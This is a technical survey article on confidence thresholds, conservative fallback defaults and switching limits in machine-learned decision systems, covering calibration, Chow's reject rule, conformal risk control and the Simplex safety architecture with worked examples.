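# Confidence thresholds, conservative defaults and switching limits in machine-learned decision systems

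## The three safeguards and the errors they trade

Confidence thresholds, conservative defaults and switching limits are safeguards for machine-learned models that choose repeatedly among a few options, such as which server should take incoming traffic or which rule a fund should use to invest. At each decision time the model, called the *selector*, proposes an option and attaches a *confidence score*, a number that should rise with the chance that the proposal is right. A *gate* executes the proposal if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise executes the *default*, a conservative option that the designers chose beforehand. A *switching cap* limits how often the executed option may change.

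The confidence threshold is the oldest of the three safeguards. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces models that can abstain back to 1970 papers by Chow and by Hellman. A model that abstains on an X-ray hands the case over and has nothing more to decide. A selector that runs for months has to do something at every step, and switching has its own drawbacks, so the default and the switching limit matter as much as the threshold.

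### The parts of one system

Sakurai, Ogawa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Objective Selection with Safeguards and LLM Oversight for Financial Decision-Making*, describe a system that has all the parts. It decides which objective a portfolio optimiser should pursue: return-seeking, downside-risk (avoiding losses) or risk-adjusted (return weighed against risk). Decision times lie two weeks apart. At each time $t$ the selector, a linear classifier, reads summary statistics of recent returns and gives each objective a probability. The most probable objective is the raw proposal $o_t^{\text{raw}}$. With a threshold $\tau$, a confidence score $c_t$ and downside-risk as the default $o^{\text{def}}$, the gate executes

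$$o_t = o_t^{\text{raw}} \ \text{ if } c_t \ge \tau, \qquad o_t = o^{\text{def}} \ \text{ if } c_t < \tau.$$

The score $c_t$ is the highest probability minus the second highest, not the probability that the proposal is correct. If the three probabilities are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the score is 0.15, and the proposal fails at Sakurai and colleagues' main setting of $\tau = 0.2$. If they are 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, the score is 0.22 and the proposal passes, even though the classifier gives it a lower probability than the first.

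A counter then looks back over a trailing window of $k$ steps and adds up the changes in the executed option:

$$N_t = \left| \lbrace\, j \ge 2 \;:\; t-k < j \le t \ \text{ and } \ o_j \ne o_{j-1} \,\rbrace \right|,$$

where the bars give the size of the set, that is, the number of steps $j$ in the window at which the option differs from the one before. If the count exceeds a maximum $s_{\max}$, the system executes the default. Since this check comes before execution, the count has to treat the option that has just come through the gate as if it were already running. Last in line is an optional language model that may accept the result or override it to the default, and can do nothing else. Sakurai and colleagues did not test this auditor, and they report no results for the cap.

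The table follows four decision times with invented scores, a threshold of 0.2, a window of three steps and a maximum of two changes.

| Time | Proposal | Confidence | Executed option | Switch count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | return-seeking | 0.35 | return-seeking | 0 |
| 2 | risk-adjusted | 0.05 | downside-risk (gate) | 1 |
| 3 | return-seeking | 0.30 | return-seeking | 2 |
| 4 | risk-adjusted | 0.45 | downside-risk (cap) | 3 |

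At time 2 the gate rejects a weak proposal and executes the default, which changes the option because the system was running return-seeking. At time 4 the selector is more confident than at any time before, but executing its proposal would bring the count of changes to three, so the cap executes the default instead. That is also a change from return-seeking, so the count reaches three anyway, and the cap has overridden a confident proposal without preventing a change. It first prevents one at time 5, when the system is already running the default and an override keeps it there.

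A strict cap would forbid the third change outright. *Mixed-integer Second-Order Cone Programming for Multi-period Scheduling of Flexible AC Transmission System* (2025) uses such a cap for power grids, with a constraint in the scheduling problem that limits how many device activations and transformer adjustments may happen in each time step. Other designs damp changes through hysteresis, which sets a higher threshold for leaving the current option than for keeping it, or through a minimum dwell time after each change.

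*Coverage* is the share of decisions on which the proposal passes the gate, three out of four in this run, and the *gating rate* is the share on which it fails, one out of four. The *switch rate* is the share of pairs of consecutive decisions between which the executed option changes, here three out of three. *GLiDE* (2026) pairs coverage with *selective risk*, the share of errors among the proposals that passed. Raising the threshold usually lowers coverage and is meant to lower selective risk. Selective risk excludes outcomes on the rejected cases.

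### What can go wrong

*Misselection* means executing an option that turns out worse than another available option by more than a stated tolerance. Write $u(t,o)$ for the result that option $o$ would have brought from time $t$ onward, which for the portfolio system means over the following six months. A misselection then occurs when

$$\max_{o} u(t,o) - u(t,o_t) > \epsilon.$$

Sakurai and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.02 so that a near tie does not count as an error. The definition applies to the executed option, regardless of who or what chose it, so a default that does badly is also a misselection.

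*Operational instability* is the harm caused by change itself, whether or not each choice was good. In a portfolio it means turnover, since a new objective requires new trades. In machinery it can mean wear or oscillation. *Decentralized Approach to Detect and Eliminate Flapping Phenomena due to Flexible Resources* (2025) models two transformers in series that adjust their voltage in discrete steps, using fixed rules and no learning. Each is set to keep its own part of the line within 1% of the target voltage. Each transformer's corrections trigger corrections by the other, so both cycle between the ends of their range and the voltage swings by about 5% either way.

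Instability also harms people, and retraining is a common cause. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) notes that after an update, a lender may refuse an applicant it would have approved before, even if the new model is more accurate on average. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) adds that users can perceive a model as unstable even when its overall performance has not changed, though some changed predictions are welcome because they correct an error. A raw count of changes does not distinguish these from harmful ones. In the portfolio data, the best objective in hindsight changed at about 82% of the steps, so a system that never switched would have been very stable but often wrong.

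*Missed opportunity* is the gain lost when the default, or staying put, replaces a proposal that would have done better. A decision counts as both missed opportunity and misselection if the gate discards a proposal that would have beaten the default by more than the tolerance. In access control, a low denial rate for legitimate requests can hide missed opportunity. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examines models that grant or deny access requests. With a threshold of 0.95, one model denied only one in 20,000 legitimate requests, but it escalated 75.7% of legitimate requests instead of granting them.

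The same work assumes a cost for an escalation, expressed as a fraction of the cost of a wrongful denial. Changing this assumption changes which design costs least, even though the accuracy figures stay the same. If the assumed cost is below 0.0023, a threshold of 0.95 costs least among the designs that keep the false-positive rate within 0.02. Between about 0.10 and 0.17, the threshold that costs least is 0.7. Above roughly 0.21, a different design does better than any of these thresholds.

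A stricter confidence threshold is not automatically safer, even when judged only by cost. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) includes a conventional text classifier that either routes a support ticket or leaves it to triage. On the data used to choose the threshold, the cost fell from 0.493 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.461 at 0.6, then rose to 0.654 at 0.9.

### The default is also a decision

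The default is itself an action with consequences. In the portfolio system, it buys and holds securities under a loss-averse objective, and it can miss a rising market. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) gives examples that affect people more directly. The fallback for a power grid cuts supply to users in rotation, so the designers have to decide who loses electricity and for how long. The fallback for traffic control switches signals to fixed-time plans.

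Doing nothing is also a choice, and analysts using STPA, a method of hazard analysis, assess it as one. For every control command, they ask whether a hazard could result from not giving it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or stopping it too soon (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*).

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared holding still with retreating as fallbacks for a simulated robot arm. Under a learned policy, the arm carried a conductive object past a charged battery cell, where touching both terminals at once would cause a short circuit. A filter based on geometry, not on a confidence score, rejected dangerous movements. When the arm then held still, the share of completed tasks was 28 to 30 percentage points lower than when it retreated, and the hazard was no smaller, even though stopping looks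 like the more cautious option.

Low confidence justifies passing a case to a fallback only if the fallback does better on such cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) express this as a formula in *Predict Responsibly*. Methods for training a model to reject usually penalize it by a fixed amount for every case it passes on. Madras and colleagues instead use the actual loss of whoever decides next, and they prove that the fixed penalty is the special case in which that decision-maker does equally well on every case, which real decision-makers do not. In their example, a model is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma and so passes such cases to a doctor, who is even worse at it. The model should answer these cases itself, despite its low confidence.

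A robot that is safe only because it stops constantly is not useful, as *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) observes, so evaluations should measure how often the robot falls back as well as its collision rate. *READY or Not* (2026) applies similar reasoning to business software and counts human review as part of the policy under evaluation, with its own cost. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that one failed sensor or model can invalidate both the permission to act and the assumptions behind the fallback, a dependence that testing the gate and default separately would miss.

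### What a confidence score means, and when it stops meaning it

A threshold of 0.8 is a reliable guide to accuracy only if the scores have *calibration*. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this to mean that, for example, about 80 of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 should be right. Formally, if $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the score, then $\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p) = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. In practice, one calculates the expected calibration error by sorting predictions into bins by score, finding the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins.

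Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their time were overconfident. A small network of an older type had an average confidence close to its accuracy, whereas a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence substantially above its accuracy. Overconfidence lets through proposals that a confidence threshold was meant to stop. Correcting the confidence after training often helped, and on most of their datasets a method with a single adjustable parameter was enough. The correction needs held-out data, which they assumed came from the same distribution as the later test cases.

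*Distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, undermines that assumption. Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found in a large benchmark that the usual corrections after training fall short once the inputs shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) still treats shift as a major issue for calibration, despite newer methods. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for rejecting a case, which help explain the difficulty. A case may be ambiguous, because the options overlap or the model is too simple to tell them apart, or novel, because the training data contained nothing like it. A probability gap responds to ambiguity but can miss novelty altogether, since a linear classifier gives a large gap for any case far from the boundary between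 its options, even if the training data contained nothing in that region.

Regular retraining reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The portfolio system retrains at every step on a window of 30 past decision times, but it can use only those whose six-month results are complete. That leaves at most about 18 cases, all at least half a year old. If the market changed direction last month, the selector hasn't learned from that change yet, and its confidence score may not reflect this gap.

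### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical proofs cover every case that meets their assumptions. Many bound *regret*, the total shortfall of a decision rule against a stated comparison, usually the best single option in hindsight. Others bound one particular harm. A small result of this kind in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* shows that if the fallback shares out power cuts in proportion and enforces a cap on disparity, the disparity stays below the cap for as long as the fallback is active. This gives assurance about fairness during the fallback, but not about whether the fallback started at the right moment.

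Replay runs a decision rule over recorded data. Sakurai and colleagues had the later prices and could rerun the same optimiser under each of the three objectives, so they could compute each objective's result at every decision time. Replay can then measure misselection and missed opportunity directly, provided the system's own trades would not have moved the prices. Medical records rarely allow this because they contain only what followed the treatment the patient received, so researchers have to estimate the outcome of the other treatment.

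Randomised trials avoid the gap by assigning the system to some patients or sites and not to others. They measure the effect of the whole arrangement, including how staff respond to it, but they seldom show which safeguard produced the effect and may enrol too few patients to detect rare harms. Operating records show how often gates and caps act under real load, but they usually lack a comparison because nobody observes how a blocked proposal would have turned out.

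Incident reports can show how a failure unfolded, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the US road-safety regulator, but they need not state how many vehicles they run or how far these drive. The counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure, and a company with better data recording may report more crashes because it learns of more. For medical devices, the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* rules out using its reports to compare event rates and cautions that a report alone does not establish that the device caused the harm. Crash reports under the NHTSA order also miss overcaution that causes no crash, such as when a car stops for no reason and blocks a lane.

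## When a confidence threshold improves decisions

A confidence threshold improves decisions when it rejects the proposals that have a lower expected payoff than the default. Designers who know the payoffs and the probability that each proposal is right can calculate the best threshold with simple algebra, but they usually have to estimate both.

### The threshold follows from the payoffs

Suppose a right proposal earns $G$, a wrong one loses $L$ and the default earns $D$. If the proposal is right with probability $p$, executing it has an expected payoff of $pG-(1-p)L$. This exceeds $D$ when

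$$p > \frac{D+L}{G+L}.$$

If $G=1$ and $L=3$, one wrong proposal cancels the gain from three right ones. The threshold is then $3/4=0.75$ if the default earns nothing and $3.4/4=0.85$ if it earns 0.4. A proposal with an 80% chance of being right has an expected payoff of 0.2, so the gate should execute it when the default earns nothing and reject it when the default earns 0.4.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In its usual form, the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and $c$ for a rejection, and the best rule rejects whenever the highest probability is $1-c$ or less. The payoffs above give $c=(G-D)/(G+L)$, which is 0.25 and 0.15 in the two examples. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the rejection penalty should be below 0.5, the average penalty for a random guess between two options, because otherwise answering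 every time would carry a lower penalty than rejecting.

Chow's model assigns a fixed cost to rejection, but a default's payoff varies from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) makes the cost a function $c(x)$ of the case $x$, so the threshold varies too. If the default earns 0.7 in three quarters of cases and loses 0.5 in the rest, its average payoff is still 0.4, but the right thresholds are 0.925 where it earns and 0.625 where it loses. A single threshold of 0.85 is therefore too low where the default earns and too high where it loses. In a case where the default loses, this threshold rejects a proposal with an 80% chance of being right, which is worth 0.2, and the system loses 0.5 instead.

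The default may also be one of the options that the selector can propose, as the downside-risk objective is in the portfolio system. Suppose the default is the right option with probability $q$ and, like any other option, earns $G$ when right and loses $L$ when wrong. Then $D=qG-(1-q)L$, and the threshold reduces to $q$. Since the selector proposes the most probable option, $p$ is never below $q$, and rejecting its proposal cannot improve the expected result. Rejecting can still help if the default loses less than the other options when it is wrong, or if the probabilities are unreliable. Designers who call a default conservative are usually relying on the smaller loss, which they can check in past data.

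### What each further rejection buys

Chow also related the error rate to the rejection rate. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates his result that the slope of the curve plotting errors against rejections equals the error probability at which the rule starts to reject. This is because a small rise in the threshold affects only the cases at the margin. At a threshold of 0.6, those cases are wrong 40% of the time, so ten further rejections prevent four errors on average. At 0.95, ten further rejections prevent half an error. As the threshold rises, each further rejection therefore prevents fewer errors, provided the probabilities are accurate.

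Often nobody can measure the loss from a default in the same units as the loss from an error, for example when errors harm patients and rejections take up staff time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares Chow's approach, which assigns a loss to each rejection, with two that don't need one. One maximises coverage at an acceptable selective risk, and the other minimises selective risk at a fixed coverage. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of rule, differing only in the cutoff: execute a proposal if its expected loss is below the cutoff and reject it if above. Where many cases sit exactly at the cutoff, the rule may have to accept a fraction of them at random to hit the target.

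Such a rule only needs a score that ranks cases correctly by expected loss. Calibration matters when designers compute the threshold from payoffs. A score that is always 0.1 too high still ranks cases correctly, so it works well with a threshold picked from data. But with a computed threshold of 0.85, it would admit proposals that are right only 75% of the time. The equivalence also requires a rejection to lead to the same loss in every case. If the default's payoff varies, ranking the proposals perfectly by risk can still send the wrong ones to the default.

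### The Confidence Gate Theorem

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, a single-author preprint, gives the exact condition under which raising the threshold never makes the accepted proposals less accurate. Let $A(\tau)$ be the accuracy among proposals with a score of at least $\tau$, and let $M(a,b)$ be the accuracy in the band of scores from $a$ up to but not including $b$. Then $A$ never falls as the threshold rises if and only if

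$$M(a,b)\le A(b)\quad\text{for all } a<b.$$

In words, no band of confidence may be more accurate than everything above it.

The proof splits the proposals that pass at $a$ into those in the band and those that would also pass at $b$. With $w$ for the share that would also pass at $b$,

$$A(a)=w\,A(b)+(1-w)\,M(a,b).$$

So $A(a)$ is a weighted average of $A(b)$ and $M(a,b)$. If the band is no more accurate than what lies above it, the average cannot exceed $A(b)$, and raising the threshold from $a$ to $b$ does no harm to accuracy. If some band is more accurate than what lies above it, the average exceeds $A(b)$, and the same move lowers accuracy. (Both groups have to contain some cases. The preprint's statement includes $b$ in the band, but its proof uses the version given here.)

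Doku calls the condition straightforward and sees its use in a pre-deployment check that sorts held-out cases into bands by score and looks for inversions. A stricter condition is that expected accuracy never falls as the score rises. It implies the band condition, but the band condition can hold without it. Suppose a score has three equally common levels, and proposals at those levels are right 70%, 60% and 95% of the time, from low to high. Accuracy dips at the middle level, but accuracy among accepted cases still climbs from 75% to 77.5% to 95% as the threshold rises. If the levels are instead right 60%, 90% and 70% of the time, accuracy among accepted cases rises from 73% to 80%, then drops to 70% when only the top level is accepted. Comparing neighbouring bands would flag an inversion in both examples, but only the second, with its overconfident top level, breaks the band condition.

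An inversion may come from the score rather than the problem. Doku first scored advertising data from the company Criteo with hand-tuned weights, and 9.31% of low-confidence sessions led to a conversion, such as a purchase, against 6.92% in the middle band. With a logistic regression on the same features, the conversion rate rose with confidence, from 4.79% to 7.56% to 14.48% across the three bands. The condition also held in hospital records but failed in film ratings that drifted over time.

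The theorem covers only accepted cases, so it does not show whether the system as a whole gains. The table uses an invented score with three equally common levels, at which proposals are right 80%, 90% and 95% of the time. The payoffs are $G=1$ and $L=3$.

| Levels accepted | Accuracy among accepted | Average payoff if $D=0$ | Average payoff if $D=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.3% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
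| Middle and high | 92.5% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| High only | 95.0% | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| None | – | 0 | 0.40 |

Accuracy among accepted cases rises with each increase in the threshold, as the theorem predicts. When the default earns nothing, each increase lowers the average payoff, because even the least confident proposals are worth executing. If the default earns 0.4 instead, the best gate rejects only the lowest confidence level, which is consistent with the computed threshold of 0.85.

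### What different scores measure

The payoff formula uses the probability that the proposal is right. The natural choice is the selector's highest probability, which works if it is calibrated. The portfolio system instead uses the gap between the two highest probabilities, which does not determine the highest one. With three options and a gap of 0.2, the highest probability can be anywhere from 0.47 (if the other two tie at 0.27) to 0.60 (if the other two are 0.40 and zero). If a right proposal gains as much as a wrong one loses and the default earns nothing, the payoff threshold is 0.5. This falls inside that range, so a gap of 0.2 is not enough to decide whether to act.

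If the gap between the top two of three options is $g$, the top probability lies between $(1+2g)/3$ and $(1+g)/2$. Guaranteeing a top probability of at least 0.75 therefore requires a gap of at least 0.625, which would reject some proposals whose top probability does reach 0.75. With only two options, the gap is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the top probability, so either score can replace the other.

Ensemble disagreement is the spread in predictions among several models that may differ only in their random starting points. A wide spread suggests that the data do not determine the answer. Because the spread is not a probability, designers have to choose its threshold from data or first convert it into a chance of being right. In the film ratings, Doku found that disagreement gave a better ranking under drift than a count of past observations did, though not a perfect one. Models trained on the same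 history can agree on an answer that has since become wrong.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence that language models state with confidence derived from their internal probabilities and then calibrated. Across four models, the expected calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for calibrated confidence. Even an average error of 0.16 is large when a change in the default's payoff from 0 to 0.4 moves the right threshold by only 0.10. Stated confidence still helped predict when the models would decline to answer, even after the analysis accounted for calibrated confidence. However, *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that current models may fail to turn stated confidence into a sensible choice between answering and abstaining, which is a reason to apply the threshold outside the model.

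### Choosing a threshold from calibration data

When the score is not a trustworthy probability, designers can pick the threshold from past cases with known outcomes, provided they have enough cases to tell whether a gate helps at all. *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers a fallback that has its own expected loss. Diverting the least confident cases to this fallback reduces expected loss if the share of wrong proposals among them exceeds a break-even level. In the notation used here, that level is $(G-D)/(G+L)$, or one minus the payoff threshold. With a default worth 0.4, more than 15% of the diverted proposals must be wrong.

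The number of cases needed to establish this grows with the inverse square of the margin above break-even. The formula of Jiang and colleagues gives about 460 cases for a margin of 0.10 and about 1,840 for a margin of 0.05, if the gate diverts 30% of cases, the score ranks a right answer above a wrong one 75% of the time and the chance of error is 5%. One of their benchmarks had 203 examples, where the formula gives 1,898. On that benchmark, the best case-by-case rule had a slightly higher loss than always taking the same action (0.755 against 0.752), while a coarser rule that chose one action per group of similar cases reduced the loss to 0.720.

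*Conformal risk control* turns calibration data into a threshold with a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, state it for any bounded loss that can only fall as a setting becomes more cautious. For a gate, let $\ell_i(\tau)$ be 1 if proposal $i$ would pass at threshold $\tau$ and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Given $n$ calibration cases and a target $\alpha$, the method takes the lowest threshold for which

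$$\frac{\ell_1(\tau)+\dots+\ell_n(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The probability that the next proposal passes and is wrong is then at most $\alpha$. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 5\%$, the designer sets the lowest threshold that accepts no more than four wrong proposals among the 99.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the next case as an error in advance. Someone who could see all $n+1$ outcomes could choose the lowest threshold that keeps the share of errors among them within $\alpha$. The formula's threshold is at least as strict, because it assumes the unknown case is an error, and a stricter threshold never adds an error. If the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its chance of being an error is at most $\alpha$. This holds for any model and score, and a poor score only makes the gate reject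 more cases.

Small samples limit the targets the method can guarantee. The portfolio system has about 18 completed cases at a time, and since $1/19$ is about 0.053, the method can't guarantee a target below 5.3% unless the gate rejects everything. The guarantee also holds only on average over both the calibration data and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp's pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%.

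A 5% target here limits wrong accepted proposals to 5% of all decisions, including rejections. If only a fifth of proposals are accepted, a quarter of those could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Most people who set a threshold want to control the accuracy of accepted proposals, which is harder because that accuracy can fall as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, expresses this accuracy as a loss of 0 for an accepted right proposal, 1 for an accepted wrong one and $\alpha$ for a rejection. Rejecting a right proposal then raises the loss, and rejecting a wrong one lowers it. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already shown that the original method can miss its target by almost any amount if caution can raise the loss.

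One repair for non-monotone losses replaces each case's loss with the worst value it takes at any higher threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes both this repair and a variant that applies the same idea to the average loss. The case-by-case repair is useless for controlling accuracy among accepted cases because it makes every case's loss at least $\alpha$. The 1 that conformal risk control adds to the total loss then pushes it over the limit, so the gate accepts nothing.

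Angelopoulos instead measures how stable the threshold is. Rank the cases by score, remove one, choose the threshold again and note how many places it has moved. If $K$ is the largest such move, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

$$\beta=\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

With 999 cases, a target of 10% and an average $K$ of 5, $\beta$ is 0.009. The preprint subtracts this from the accuracy of accepted proposals, which would give 89.1%. But $\beta$ bounds an average over all decisions, so the shortfall among accepted proposals is at most $\beta$ divided by the coverage. At 20% coverage that is 0.045, and the guaranteed accuracy is 85.5%. A selective gate therefore needs more calibration data than the preprint's formula implies. $K$ tends to be small when the score ranks cases well and large when the error rate fluctuates around the target over a long stretch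 of the ranking.

If a gate was already running when the calibration data was collected, the data usually lacks outcomes for rejected proposals, so it can support raising the threshold but not lowering it.

### Overriding a trusted policy as little as possible

So far, the gate has depended on the proposal's chance of being wrong. Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, also consider what the fallback would do. They start from an existing policy that people want to keep, such as a clinical routine, and look for the new policy that agrees with it most often while keeping the probability of a serious loss within a budget $\varepsilon$. A loss is serious if it reaches a cutoff the user sets.

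The best policy provably ranks cases by how much the fallback would reduce the risk, and overrides those with the largest reduction. Suppose a proposal has a 30% risk of serious loss and the fallback has a 28% risk. Overriding the proposal reduces the risk by only 2 percentage points. In another case, the proposal's risk is 15% and the fallback's is 1%, so overriding reduces the risk by 14 points, seven times as much. A gate based only on the proposal's risk would override the 30% case first.

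In practice the risks are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them from one part of the data and chooses the threshold on a separate calibration set of $n$ cases. For each candidate threshold, it counts the serious losses in the calibration set, adds one and divides by $n+1$. Among the thresholds where the result is at most $\varepsilon$, it picks the one with the fewest overrides. If the fallback can never cause a serious loss, exchangeability alone guarantees that the expected risk stays within $\varepsilon$. For any other fallback, Joshi and colleagues assume that the cases are independent and come from one fixed distribution, that the fallback's own risk is below $\varepsilon$, and that estimated benefits correspond on average to real ones. The risk may then exceed $\varepsilon$ by an amount that shrinks roughly as $\log n/n$.

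The first experiment used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible actions. Losses ranged from 0 to 10, and the cutoff for a serious loss was 7. Ordering additional tests never caused a loss above 6, so it was a safe fallback. The existing policy caused a serious loss in 4% of cases. When the limit was set at 2%, the algorithm ordered tests instead in 6% of cases and stayed within the limit, while the average loss rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Ordering tests for everyone would have prevented every serious loss but raised the average loss to 3.42.

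With lower cutoffs, no single action was safe in every case, and the fallback became whichever action had the lowest estimated risk. The second experiment sent exam questions to a small language model or to a larger one that reasons at length before it answers. The larger model was the fallback, and it was wrong 23.4% of the time. Both experiments included a comparison policy that overrode randomly chosen cases to meet the same budget.

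| Task | Risk budget | Overridden by score | Overridden at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, cutoff 4 | 10% | 9% | 22% |
| X-rays, cutoff 3 | 10% | 11% | 22% |
| X-rays, cutoff 2 | 10% | 16% | 19% |
| Exam questions | 25% | 78% | 91% |
| Exam questions | 30% | 48% | 63% |
| Exam questions | 35% | 25% | 36% |

Choosing by score needed fewer overrides in every row. For the exam questions, Joshi and colleagues report that it used 12 to 19% less computation than random choice. But their formula for computation counts only the model that gives the answer, while the score uses internal states of both models, so the real reduction is probably smaller. They do not claim to have verified that the conditions for their guarantee held in this experiment.

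The third experiment used synthetic data, so the best possible policy was known. With a completely safe fallback and a risk budget of 18%, the algorithm cut the risk from 23.2% to about 17.5% and left 89.6% of decisions unchanged, compared with 91.4% for the best possible policy. Without a safe fallback, the risk was about 18.6%, a small excess over the budget that the weaker guarantee allows.

### When the data drift

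Both real-data experiments split their data at random, and the synthetic cases all came from one distribution, so the calibration and test cases were exchangeable by construction. Exchangeability is not guaranteed in deployment, where a selector is calibrated on past cases and applied to later ones. If proposals were wrong 10% of the time during calibration and are wrong 30% of the time now, a threshold chosen to keep accepted errors at 5% of decisions may admit far more, and the guarantee no longer applies.

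Data can fail to be exchangeable even without a lasting change. In the portfolio system, two neighbouring decisions share about 24 of the 26 weeks that determine their outcomes. Eighteen such cases contain much less information than eighteen independent ones, and the most recent cases resemble the next decision more than the oldest do.

Adaptive conformal methods answer this objection by continuing to calibrate during use. A simple version for a gate, with scores between 0 and 1, moves the threshold after each decision:

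$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the system executed a proposal that proved wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the step size. An error raises the threshold, and every decision without one lowers it a little. Adding up the changes over $T$ decisions gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t=\alpha+\frac{\tau_{T+1}-\tau_1}{\eta T}.$$

The threshold cannot rise far above 1, because above 1 no proposal passes, so no errors occur and the threshold falls again. The last term therefore has an upper limit that shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate, no matter how the data drift. The update also does not require the outcomes of rejected proposals.

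The limit becomes useful sooner when decisions are frequent. With a starting threshold of 0.8, a target of 5% and a step size of 0.05, the error share after 1,000 decisions is at most half a percentage point above the target. After 26 decisions, a year's worth for the portfolio system, it could still be 19 points above. The calculation also assumes that each outcome is known before the next decision, but the portfolio system waits six months to learn each outcome. And because the limit applies to the average, errors can still cluster just after a sudden change, when they may do the most harm.

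Doku accepts that adaptive methods can often restore statistical guarantees under drift, but objects that moving the threshold doesn't repair a score that measures the wrong thing. For example, a count of past observations measures how much the system has learned about a user's old tastes, not whether those tastes have changed. If right and wrong proposals get similar scores, an adaptive gate can hold errors down only by rejecting both. It may then meet its error target by executing almost nothing, with the default producing nearly all of the system's results.

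## What a conservative default can guarantee

Designers who trust their default can use it to provide guarantees that don't require a calibrated confidence score. Control engineers use it to keep a machine out of dangerous states, and researchers in online learning use it to keep total reward from falling too far. It can also limit the risk that a policy learned from recorded data does much worse than the one it replaces.

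### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified high-performance controller, such as a neural network, with a simpler default controller that engineers have proved safe. A decision module chooses between them based on the machine's physical state rather than the model's confidence.

In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) call a state *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint. The *recoverable set* contains the admissible states from which the safe controller can keep the machine in that set forever. It is usually smaller than the set of all admissible states.

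A cart that drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs $10^2/(2\cdot5)=10$ m to stop. If it is still moving at 10 m/s with 9 m left, its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. If the decision module waited until 5 m were left to brake, the cart would hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

Falling back at exactly 10 m is also too late, because the module only checks at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 s and the learned controller can accelerate by up to 2 m/s². Before the next check, the cart could travel 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s, at which speed it needs 10.40 m to stop. The module therefore has to fall back at any distance below 11.41 m. With distance $d$, speed $v$, interval $T$, maximum acceleration $a$ and braking $b$, it falls back when

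$$d < vT+\tfrac12 aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

This is the *forward switching condition* for the cart. In general, the module falls back if the machine could reach an unrecoverable state before the next check.

The *reverse switching condition* determines when the learned controller regains control, by checking several intervals ahead. Suppose the cart starts braking at 11.3 m. If one safe interval were enough, the learned controller would regain control after only 0.2 s, with the cart still moving at 9 m/s, and might lose it again at the next check. Requiring five safe intervals keeps the brakes on for 1.8 s, until the cart has slowed to 1 m/s, and avoids rapid switching back and forth at the boundary. Requiring ten would make the fallback permanent, because the cart would need 1.4 m of free space even at rest, and it stops at 1.3 m.

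The cart starts in the recoverable set, and the safety proof shows that it stays there from one check to the next. If the learned controller is in command and the forward condition does not hold, even its worst action leaves the cart recoverable. If the safe controller is in command, the cart stays recoverable by definition. The proof uses only the physical limits on what the learned controller can make the cart do, so the guarantee holds even if that controller is wrong every time.

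Mehmood and colleagues extend the argument to groups of robots, each with its own decision module. When a constraint involves two robots, such as the distance between them, each robot is responsible for half of it. If both meet their half, the pair is safe without having to negotiate.

### Simplex around learned controllers

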